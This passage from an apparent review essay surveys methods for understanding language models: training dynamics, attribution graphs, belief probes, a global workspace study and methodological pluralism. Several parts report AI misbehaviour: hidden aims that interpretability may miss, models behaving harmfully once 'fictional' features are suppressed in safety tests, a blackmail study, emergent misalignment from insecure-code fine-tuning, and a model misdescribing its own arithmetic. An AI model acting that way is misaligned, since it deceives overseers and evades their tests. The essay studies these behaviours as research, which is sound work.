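When u is tiny, it grows slowly because its rate of growth depends on its size. If s is 1 and u starts at one millionth, u takes 5.8 units of time to reach 0.1, but only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. A stronger pattern, with s equal to 2, would be 90 per cent learned after 4.2 units, before the weaker one had reached 0.1. Larger networks of this simplified kind also learn the strongest patterns first, each after a long delay. A plateau followed by a jump therefore doesn't require a moment of insight or a change in the rules of training.

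The learning rate, η, sets how far each training step moves the weights. If the loss is pictured as a valley of steepness s, a weight at distance w from the bottom has a loss of sw²/2, and one step changes w to (1 − ηs)w. If η is 0.01 and s is 150, the weight overshoots the bottom but ends up half as far away. If s is 250, it ends up 1.5 times as far away and moves further out with each step. The weight approaches the bottom only if s is below 2/η, which is 200 here. In experiments with image classifiers, the steepness rose during training until it reached about 2/η and then stayed close to it. Theorists can explain why it stops rising, because overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, but they can only partly explain why it rises.

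Theorists in this field have worked out how to adjust a network's settings as it grows wider, so developers can already find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. Theorists have also studied induction heads, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that longer texts delay the heads' appearance.

The scaling law remains largely unexplained. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can reliably predict its exponents for realistic networks before training. Most of the exact results come from networks far simpler than a language model. These limitations are a fair reason to doubt that a complete theory is close, but the learning-rate method shows that theorists can explain a useful part of training without one.

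### Abilities and values that the loss does not reveal

The loss is an average over so many tokens that learning an important ability can barely change it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns arithmetic so well that its loss on these tokens falls from 2.3 to 0.1. The average loss falls by 0.00022, which is less than a hundredth of the difference between the published and corrected predictions for Chinchilla. Induction heads produced a visible bump in the loss curve only because repetition is so common in text.

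A developer training a larger model can therefore predict its loss fairly confidently while being quite unsure what it will be able to do. Bowman compares this to buying a mystery box. When researchers tested models of different sizes on 202 tasks, performance generally improved with size, but on individual tasks it could rise gradually, jump, stay level, fluctuate or get worse.

The loss is even less informative about values. A base model lowers it by predicting the words of both villains and nurses, so a low loss does not indicate which character will answer a user. Simon and colleagues accept that researchers can't answer questions about meaning with learning mechanics alone, because it is too low-level. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside a trained network to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They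 expect researchers to need all three.

Researchers can still use the methods of a physical study if they add a measurement of the behaviour that concerns them. Schreiber and Goldstein did this by testing for harmful answers throughout training on insecure code. The loss on the code alone could not have shown when misalignment appeared.

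## Tracing single computations: the model as a mechanism

The loss also doesn't show how a model reaches a particular answer. Researchers who treat a model as a mechanism try to follow a single computation through the network, much as a biologist traces how a cell breaks down sugar. They want a description much simpler than the full calculation.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". A person would probably reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised that "Austin" follows sentences like this one.

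A network's individual units are hard to interpret because each one does many unrelated jobs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement network to reproduce the units' work with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They named the important ones by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped features with related meanings.

They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features influenced one another on the way to the answer. In simplified form, the influence of one feature on another is

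contribution = a(source) × w(source → target),

where a is how active the first feature is on this prompt and w is the strength of the link between the two. If a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and a link of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 1. Removing the weakest influences leaves a graph that a person can read.

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that lead the model to name a capital. Together, these two paths produce the answer "Austin". There is weaker evidence that some Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

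The graph describes the replacement network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed Claude's own activations.

| Change inside the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the Dallas features | Other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Sacramento |

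The last result is the most convincing because the California features came from a different prompt, about Oakland, and the Dallas prompt doesn't mention California. If the model had only memorised the sentence about Dallas, that would not explain why it answered "Sacramento".

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds only the last digit. Its feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

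When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's explanations but learned to add through adjustments that made its answers more accurate, and nothing in training forced the description to match the method.

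The last-digit feature is also active in texts that contain no sums. One is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model evidently learned a piece of arithmetic that it could use in different settings.

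### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from these. Even in the published examples, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The replacement network doesn't reproduce the original exactly. It also leaves out the attention heads, so the researchers copied the attention patterns from the original without explaining them. The examples show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

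This matters to anyone searching for a hidden aim. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having one, and the method detects such aims a quarter of the time without false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a hidden aim falls only to

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 0.077,

or 7.7 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that finding nothing should reassure people very little.

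### Probes for beliefs

A circuit explains how a model reached an answer. Researchers who treat the model as a mind may want to know something else, namely what it believes. They usually look for beliefs with probes. They record the model's activations for statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", label each statement true or false, and train the probe to predict the label. A simple probe calculates

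p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where h is the list of activations and training sets the direction w and the number b. The probe never sees the statements themselves.

Accurate predictions are not enough to establish that a model has beliefs. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, the philosophers Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede discuss four stricter conditions proposed by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein. The model's internal states should generally be accurate, fit together logically, work in the same way across topics, and guide what the model does.

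An early truth probe failed the condition of accuracy, because it had not found a general representation of truth. Its creators had trained it on affirmative statements, and it did not work on negated ones. Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests a reason. They found two directions related to truth, one that works for all statements and one that reverses when a statement contains a negation. In a simplified version,

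h = t × g + t × n × q.

Here g is the general direction and q is the reversing one. The label t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum g + q. If g and q are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2, a true affirmative statement scores 1 + 4 = 5. A true negated statement scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe classifies it as false. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can find g.

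A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so researchers also need to steer the model to check whether it uses what the probe found. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark steered models along a truth direction, which changed whether the models treated statements as true or false.

The labels cause a harder problem, because the researcher chooses them. In the network trained on Othello moves, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a probe trained to detect whether statements are true might instead detect whether experts widely believe them, because the two labels match on almost every statement in a typical dataset. To tell them apart, a researcher needs statements that experts once believed but that turned out to be false.

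### Chalmers's case and the objection from behaviour

In 2025, Chalmers argued for "propositional interpretability", or explaining an AI system through its attitudes to propositions. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as "it is raining", and a system might believe it, doubt it or want it to be true. People explain one another mainly in these terms, and he expects them to be central to explaining AI too. His long-term goal is a "thought log" that would record a system's relevant beliefs, desires and other attitudes over time.

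Such a log would be very useful for safety. A list of active features might include "shutdown" and "email" without showing whether the model has a goal of preventing a shutdown or is only processing text about one. Existing tools are much better at finding concepts than at finding claims or the model's attitude to them.

Friedman and Duede doubt that these tools can identify beliefs without much more evidence from behaviour. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and argue accordingly without believing it. Either state could guide what she says in court, so an observer would have to watch her elsewhere to tell them apart, for example when she decides whether to lend the client money. A probe trained on labelled sentences cannot make this distinction, because both states could produce the same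 labels.

They raise a similar problem for intentions. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet, and found that features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". In another 25 poems, they inserted a planned word of their choosing, and the model ended the line with it 70 per cent of the time.

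The philosopher Iwan Williams hesitates to call such states intentions, partly because a rhyme the model has not chosen can still influence the line, whereas a person who intends to do something has settled on doing it. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a plan B open while carrying out plan A. The features alone therefore can't show whether the model has committed to a rhyme.

Friedman and Duede take their alternative from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects through an electric field they produce, and researchers first studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. The researchers realised that prey produce much more local signals only after they watched the fish hunt. When they tested local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede want researchers to similarly vary a model's conversations,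 tools and instructions, and use what they observe to decide what to look for inside the model.

They also point out that we can answer some practical questions from behaviour alone. Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models, for example, whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. A company can act on this result without deciding whether the models believe anything.

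Behaviour is less helpful for working out how the model does the sum, because it would answer 95 whichever method it used, and its own account of the method is wrong. A long study of its mistakes might suggest the two paths, but changing the features tests them directly. Friedman and Duede accept that such research is worth doing, but not that it should come first.

### A workspace inside Claude

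Researchers can also look for structures larger than a belief or a circuit, such as one that resembles part of the human mind. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s, most brain processes are specialised and unconscious, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts adjusting one's posture, which happens without awareness, with planning where to shop, which a person can describe and think through.

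Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a workspace in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with information that the model could put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the network's final activations, now or later in the text, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

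J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer).

Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens multiplies a layer's activations by J, then converts the result into word scores as the model does at the end. This produces a list of words that the model is ready to use. Because J is an average over contexts, the lens separates words the model could generally output from those that happen to matter in one context.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list from the middle layers contained "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time.

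The lens would find some words in any model, so Gurnee and colleagues had to show that these directions play a special role in the model's computation. They located the hidden step in two-step questions by another method, then split its representation into a part the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the change from spreading back into the readable part.

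A workspace should also matter for only some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
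| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does an inserted French sentence change the language? | Yes | Yes |

The swap changed the model's answers when it had to report the language or reason from it, but did not affect its ability to write Spanish or notice French. Results were similar across eight passages. They also confirm the worry about probes, because the lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in all of these tasks, including those the swap did not affect.

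A search with the lens can find information that the model isn't using, and it can also miss information that the model is using. For example, Claude tracks how many characters a line contains so that it can break the line at the right place, yet the lens showed no numbers while Claude was doing this. The numbers appeared when the researchers asked for the count.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. The model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero when they removed the directions across many layers. Performance on mathematical problems fell less if the model wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

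### How far the comparison with the brain goes

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), written at Anthropic's invitation, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues called the finding a landmark. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the modern form of global workspace theory. They think the finding meets one of their two criteria for machine consciousness, that information is available for flexible use throughout the system. They see only preliminary signs of the other, that the system monitors itself.

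They also list important differences. The brain keeps information in its workspace through loops of activity between regions, while a language model passes information forward through its layers once for each token. The lens showed about 25 active words at a time, compared with the three or four items that people can usually hold in mind. But many of these words describe the same thing, and a later analysis suggested about six separate ideas across the layers.

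According to the theory, entry to the workspace is sudden. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by blending the inputs for two countries in different proportions. Early layers reflected the mixture, but from about a third of the way through the network the activations mostly settled on one country or the other. This matches the theory fairly closely, though it doesn't show that ideas compete for space as they do in the brain.

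The lens can identify only concepts that fit into a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. In a broader test, replacing one country, month, animal or number with another produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

It also doesn't provide Chalmers's thought log. A reader can't tell from a list with "user", "boss" and "lying" who is lying to whom, or whether the model believes it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the workspace as a collection of separate concepts and may miss how the model combines them.

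Still, their experiment with Spanish partly answers Friedman and Duede. It kept the passage the same, varied the model's task, and measured how an internal change affected each task. This combines the study of behaviour across contexts with the study of mechanisms. The same design could be extended to belief and acceptance by varying the stakes of a decision.

Looking inside a model also helps when its behaviour is misleading. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing them could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. This comes closer to varying a model's suspicion of a test than Anthropic's blackmail study did, although suppressing "fictional" may also change how the model understands the story.

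### From one model to another

Most of these results come from a few models made by one company. Trott describes the concern that a finding about one model may be obsolete as soon as that model's successor appears. The swaps in two-step questions worked 70 per cent of the time in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. That is encouraging, but the three models probably share much of their training.

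Researchers outside Anthropic have begun testing the findings. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, replicated some of them on a model with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another open model and concludes that the results neither establish nor rule out subjective experience.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same mechanism. Two models might both go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but in different layers. In 2025 Trott compared attention heads that attend to the previous token, like those that help form induction heads, across separately trained copies of small models. The heads developed at similar stages of training, but their locations were less consistent. A claim about what a mechanism does may therefore carry over to another model even if a claim about its location does not.

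Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the graph method on a model with only 18 layers before applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method can therefore carry over to another model, but each model needs its own replacement network, and the circuits found in one are only a guide to where to look in the next.

### Whether looking inside can settle the dispute

With each of these methods, researchers must decide what to look for. They choose the labels for a probe and name the groups of features in an attribution graph, and the lens produces words because its designers wanted to find what the model could report. Researchers who expect to find beliefs or a workspace will tend to describe their results in those terms.

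But their expectations do not determine the results. Global workspace theory predicted that Claude would still continue in Spanish after "Spanish" was swapped for "French", but Claude could have continued in French. Other researchers can accept this finding without accepting the theory, for instance by describing the word directions as a convenient format for passing results between parts of the network.

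Internal evidence can therefore count against specific claims. The "Sacramento" result is hard to reconcile with the claim that surface patterns of words explain everything a model does, although the direct link from Dallas to Austin is what we would expect if that claim were true.

Other results bear on the idea that the model plays characters. Gurnee and colleagues found a workspace in a base model, but the Assistant's point of view appeared in it only after post-training. When they suppressed part of the workspace in post-trained models, the models used flatter, more mechanical language to describe both their own experience and that of an invented person waiting for bad news. We would expect this if the model writes the Assistant's inner life the same way it writes any other character's. The result is not conclusive, since a person might also use one ability to describe her own feelings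 and imagine someone else's.

Some disagreements would remain even if researchers agreed about the effect of every swap. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than its entering such a workspace. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires a living body can accept all of their evidence and still reject that conclusion. A researcher who treats a model as a population or a cultural technology needs to know how its answers compare with those of real people, or what readers learn from them, and cannot find this out by examining the network alone.

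## The argument for using several approaches, and the objections

Methodological pluralism is the view that a field should deliberately keep several approaches in use because no single approach answers all its questions. Its defenders give several reasons, and an objection to one reason often does not apply to the others.

### Pluralism in older sciences

Many philosophers of science once hoped to unify the sciences, for example by deriving psychology from biology and biology from physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) describes how pluralism grew out of frustration with these attempts. Pluralists often compare scientific models to maps. A hiker and a bus driver need different maps of the same valley, and both maps can be accurate.

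Hasok Chang wants scientists to cultivate several systems of practice in the same field rather than merely tolerate them. He thinks each practice may produce valuable results of its own, and that practices may interact to produce results none would have reached alone.

Helen Longino writes about research on human behaviour, where different approaches emphasise different causes. A geneticist studying aggression may treat the neighbourhood as background, while a sociologist wants to measure it. Because the approaches divide up the causes differently, Longino does not expect anyone to merge them or to show that one of them is right.

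The philosopher Sandra Mitchell is more hopeful about combining approaches. She argues that explanations of a complex system at different levels are often compatible, so scientists can integrate them. Philip Kitcher defends a more temporary pluralism, in which a scientific community keeps rival lines of research open while it is uncertain which is right.

Several of these situations occur in research on language models. To explain why models give harmful answers after narrow fine-tuning, Schreiber and Goldstein point to the length of training, Marks and colleagues to the character that the examples suggest, and Wang and colleagues to a "toxic persona" feature. All three explanations could be true, since longer training could strengthen the feature and so change the character. Sandra Mitchell would hope for explanations that fit together in this way. Personality questionnaires are closer to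 Longino's case, because one researcher treats the differences between answers as noise and another treats them as data.

### Different questions at different levels

The simplest reason for using several approaches is that different questions need different units of analysis and different methods. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions by Marr's three levels and matches each level with methods from research on people.

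One method for the computational level is to compare a model's judgements with the laws of probability. For any two events,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

The probabilities of two events should add up to the probability that both happen plus the probability that at least one does. Suppose a model gives rain a 60 per cent chance, wind 30, both together 25, and at least one of them 75. The first two add up to 90 and the last two to 100, so the four judgements cannot all be right. GPT-4's judgements deviate from this rule systematically, in much the same way as people's. When researchers ask GPT-4 about the same event repeatedly, its answers also vary most for events of middling probability, as people's do.

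Researchers can use the laws of probability to detect these errors, but not to explain them. A judge who recalls *n* examples and counts how many fit would give answers with a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the probability that an example fits. This variance is greatest when p is 0.5. But answers near 0 or 100 per cent also have less room to vary, however the judge reaches them. To choose between these explanations, a researcher has to study the model's procedure, at the algorithmic level.

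The levels are harder to separate in practice. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls them a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, because researchers have to argue for where one level ends and the next begins. For example, Ku and colleagues list induction heads under implementation, but the rule these heads follow, "find what followed this token last time", is an algorithm. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, add that without some interpretation of the activations, the levels apply to a trained network only trivially, because a researcher could call the activations its representations and one run of the network its algorithm without learning anything.

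This reason for pluralism holds despite the difficulty, because two questions can differ even when the boundary between them is disputed. But it supports using each approach only for the questions it answers well, not applying all six construals to every question.

### No approach has earned a monopoly

Kitcher's argument concerns rival answers to the same question, and a simple calculation shows its force. Suppose ten research teams are considering two incompatible accounts of how models reason. Account A has a 60 per cent chance of being right and account B has 30. Each team that works on the right account has a 30 per cent chance of establishing it, independently of the others. If *n* teams work on A, the chance that someone succeeds is

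0.6 × (1 − 0.7^n) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7^(10 − n)).

This is 58 per cent if all ten teams work on A, and 76 per cent if six work on A and four on B. If every team chooses the account it thinks likelier, all ten will choose A and the community loses 18 percentage points. The tenth team adds less than one point by working on A, but would add nine by being the first to work on B.

The same calculation shows that pluralism is not always best. If B had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, the first team on it would add 0.3 points, so all ten teams should work on A.

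Researchers therefore need some idea of how likely each account is to be right, and they disagree about how to interpret the evidence. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, attribute much of the disagreement to two ideas of intelligence. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that people, animals and machines have to different degrees. Pluralists about intelligence think it consists of many capacities that suit particular surroundings and can't be ranked overall. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distances and directions it has walked, which works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest.

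Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula for universal intelligence expresses the realist idea:

intelligence = Σ w(i) × V(i),

where V(i) is how well a system achieves goals in environment i, and w(i) is the weight of that environment. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on language and 0.2 on navigation, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. If language has a weight of 0.7, the first system wins by 0.69 to 0.56. If language has a weight of 0.4, the second wins by 0.62 to 0.48. A pluralist about intelligence denies that any weights are the right ones.

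Oldenburg and colleagues argue that realists and pluralists draw opposite conclusions from the same results. When models improve across many tasks as they grow, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see better performance on tests that people chose. As one example, Oldenburg and colleagues contrast a 2023 paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 with a 2021 paper in which Melanie Mitchell doubted that such advances are first steps towards it. But Mitchell was writing two years before GPT-4's release, so the two papers draw on different evidence.

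Their account also shows a weakness in the realist interpretation. They report that realists take smooth improvement as support for a universal process and sudden jumps as support for real leaps in ability. Neither result can test the realist interpretation if both count as support for it.

Methodological pluralism does not require believing that there are several kinds of intelligence. As Oldenburg and colleagues point out, someone can believe in a single universal capacity and still use separate tests for each domain, because nobody yet knows how to measure the capacity itself. But if pluralists about intelligence count every strategy that works in its own surroundings as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

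### Methods with different weaknesses

Researchers can also use one approach to check another. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) recommend combining controlled behavioural tests with causal experiments on the network, and they use grammar as an example. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" may have identified the subject, or it may be using a shortcut that happens to work. Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which subject and verb were next to each other, and the models still got the agreement right when many words separated the two. The models could not have memorised examples of such sentences, but the result does not show what the network computes. When Lasri and colleagues erased information about singular and plural from the activations, models became worse at agreement, which suggests that they had been using that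 information.

The value of combining methods depends on how their mistakes are related. Suppose a model with a certain ability passes a test 90 per cent of the time, and a model without it passes 30 per cent of the time. If a researcher initially gives the model a 50 per cent chance of having the ability, one pass raises that to 75 per cent. Passing three such tests raises it to 96 per cent if the tests' errors are unrelated, but leaves it at 75 per cent if the tests always give the same result.

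Using methods with different names is therefore not enough. If three studies from different disciplines all use the same language model to grade the answers, they may share its mistakes.

### How human-like vocabulary narrows the choices

A further reason for pluralism is that a dominant vocabulary can make other options hard to notice. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common human-like language is in research papers. They did not simply count words such as "hallucinate". Their software hides a term such as "the model" in a sentence and uses a small language model to calculate which pronoun would fit the gap:

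A = log(P(he or she) / P(it)).

If "he" and "she" together have a probability of 0.02 and "it" has 0.01, the score is 0.69. A sentence counts as human-like if its score is above zero, and an abstract counts if it contains at least one such sentence.

Ibrahim and Cheng analysed 158,847 computer science papers that mention a system, network or model. The share of abstracts describing the technology in human-like terms rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. Among papers about language models, it rose from just over 40 to 48 per cent. In a separate collection of papers on language processing, it rose from 5 to 11 per cent between 2007 and 2022, and was highest in research on interpretability, ethics and dialogue.

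The levels are less certain than the rise. The scale on Ibrahim and Cheng's chart of the 2023–24 papers ends at 30 per cent, below all the figures they give for those years. Longer abstracts would also raise their count even if the share of human-like sentences stayed the same. If that share were 5 per cent, an abstract of six sentences would have a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one, and an abstract of nine sentences would have a 37 per cent chance.

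Counting how often certain words appear cannot show that they restrict what researchers try. To argue that they do, Ibrahim and Cheng use examples of assumptions borrowed from people and alternatives that deserve more work.

| Stage | Assumption | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Models should process language and reason as people do | Reading raw bytes instead of pieces of words; reasoning in activations instead of text |
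| Alignment | Models need to reason about human values | Detailed rules for each role; methods engineers use to keep machines within limits |
| Evaluation | Tests for people suit models | Tests based on what training should make difficult; tests with real users |
| Explaining behaviour | Human-like mistakes have human-like motives | Role play; the effects of training data and rewards |
| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Forms, suggested inputs and guided steps |

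Vocabulary has its clearest practical effect when people explain behaviour. Someone who thinks of a model's excessive agreement as a character flaw may try to fix it by telling the model to be more independent, while someone who thinks of it as output that follows the prompt too closely may examine the training data or find a use for the tendency. As an example of such a use, Ibrahim and Cheng cite a system that mirrors users' statements to help them organise their thinking.

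Other examples are weaker. Splitting text into pieces of words is not an especially human way to read, since software usually chooses the pieces by how often strings of characters occur. Reasoning in activations may improve performance, but researchers would lose the reasoning trace, which they can read even if they cannot fully trust it.

Ibrahim and Cheng accept that comparing models with people has been useful, and credit it with leading to step-by-step reasoning and training on instructions. They want researchers to use both approaches that make this comparison and approaches that don't. How researchers think of a model can also narrow their work in ways that a study of their vocabulary would miss. For example, Sucholutsky and colleagues point out that cognitive scientists have mostly used language models to study individual thinking, although much human thinking takes place in groups.

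### When construals contradict each other

Different models of the same thing can be compatible, but some scientific models contradict each other. Physicists have treated the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid for some purposes and as particles in shells for others, although it cannot literally be both. Some philosophers therefore treat such models as tools for prediction rather than as descriptions.

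Different ways of viewing language models conflict even on whether a hundred conversations contain one subject or a hundred. Much of the conflict disappears once researchers state whether their conclusions are about one model or about language models in general. The essay *tools agents and sycophantic things* takes a similarly practical view, treating each conversation as a separate subject when attributing beliefs and desires, without implying that any self persists from one conversation to the next.

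This reply fails when the question is which thing would have a mind. Counting Chalmers's threads can give a different number of minds from counting Beckmann and Butlin's model-personas in the same conversations, and both numbers are not right just because the two views are useful for different purposes. Researchers can keep both views open while they look for evidence, as Kitcher recommends, but declaring both permanently acceptable would mean giving up on the question.

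### Shelter for bad methods

A researcher whose study is criticized can reply that the critic uses a different approach. In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) support borrowing from psychology but warn that AI researchers may do it superficially, rely on a few famous theories, or drift into pseudo-science, for example by equating varied output with human creativity.

In a collection of 3,962 papers on language models from leading conferences and a journal, only 1,006, about a quarter, cited any work classed as psychology rather than computer science. Ibrahim and Cheng found anthropomorphic language in 40 to 48 per cent of abstracts on language models from roughly the same period. The two collections differ, but the comparison suggests that many researchers use psychology's vocabulary without consulting its research.

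Longino answers this objection by arguing that a scientific community needs places to publish criticism, a practice of responding to it, publicly recognised standards, and equal authority for different groups. Some critics reply that equal authority allows too much dissent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives climate scepticism as an example of dissent that can damage science.

Public standards are the main way to rule out bad research on language models. Someone who counts 300 answers from three models as 300 independent observations of language models in general can't defend this by saying that he treats models as populations, because his margin of error is wrong whichever approach he takes. Kitcher also calculated that no team should work on an approach with almost no chance of success. Pluralists can therefore answer the objection, provided they are willing to close some approaches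 down.

### Decisions that need one answer

Using several approaches can cause problems when they disagree and someone has to make a single decision, as when a company decides whether to release a model or a court decides who pays for harm. Biologists face a similar problem. They define species in several ways for different kinds of research, but conservation suffers when lists of species disagree. They can adopt one standard for conservation without claiming that it is the only correct one, though someone still has to decide whose interests that standard serves.

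The same solution works for most decisions about release and liability. The thing to evaluate is the product people use, including its tools and safeguards, and the main evidence is how often it causes harm. A patient who received dangerous advice can hold a company responsible without proving that the model believed anything. Ibrahim and Cheng cite Jessica Dai's argument that treating AI as a human-like moral agent makes accountability harder to establish.

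Oldenburg and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty for pluralists about intelligence. If people cannot judge a machine by measures that make sense to them, they might not be able to tell that it is becoming dangerous. They suggest assessing properties that involve others, such as the danger a machine poses to them. For example, a developer can compare how often two models break into the same computer system without ranking the models' intelligence.

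Decisions about welfare do not allow such a simple standard. Suppose a model holds a million conversations and something in it can suffer. There is one sufferer if the model is the subject, but there are a million if each instance is. Someone who gives the second view a probability of only 1 per cent must still expect about 10,000 sufferers, and almost all of that number comes from the view she considers very unlikely. She needs a principle for how much weight to give improbable views when the stakes are very high. Pluralism does not provide one, but choosing a single construal in advance would only hide the need for one.

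### Whether mental vocabulary is a mistake

Bender thinks mental terms are misleading, not one useful vocabulary among several. In 1985, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra complained that his colleagues failed to see how pernicious such language was. If these critics are right, variety is not a good reason to keep the mind construal.

Sceptics often argue that language models only predict tokens and so cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy", since a training objective does not determine what a network learns. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) also criticises arguments meant to debunk claims about models' minds. Explaining what caused a behaviour does not by itself rule out a mental state, since human reasoning has causes too.

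These replies show only that the critics have not proved their case. The pluralists' better reply is that a way of describing a model can be useful even if its terms turn out not to apply. Ullman altered stories from tests for children, and the results are some of the best evidence against crediting GPT-3.5 with theory of mind. Researchers who refused to compare models with people would have had no reason to write the altered stories.

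But the critics are right that researchers tend to stretch psychological words beyond their original purpose. A researcher may use "belief" to design an experiment and then write in the paper's abstract that the model believes something, which is a different claim and needs different evidence. Millière and Buckner note that researchers use words like "reasoning" and "understanding" in different senses. A study that uses such a word should define it by what the model has to do for the word to apply.

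### What disciplined pluralism requires

Critics sometimes equate pluralism with "anything goes", although few philosophers think every method is equally good. Another objection is that pluralists contradict themselves. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Scientific Pluralism*, Esther-Mirjam Sent observes that they accept only one view in the debate over pluralism, their own. They can avoid the contradiction by limiting their claim to a particular field and time. Pluralism about language models would then be a judgement about the present evidence, and researchers should give it up if one approach came to predict everything the others predict and more.

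A disciplined version needs studies that allow such a comparison, so each study should name its construal, derive a prediction that a rival construal would not make, and report how well both predicted the result. McCoy and colleagues' counting test comes close. They predicted that GPT-4 would favour common numbers, which no careful person would do. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29. Someone who compares models with people could object that a person making a quick estimate also favours 30, so defenders of the rival view should help to write its prediction before the test.

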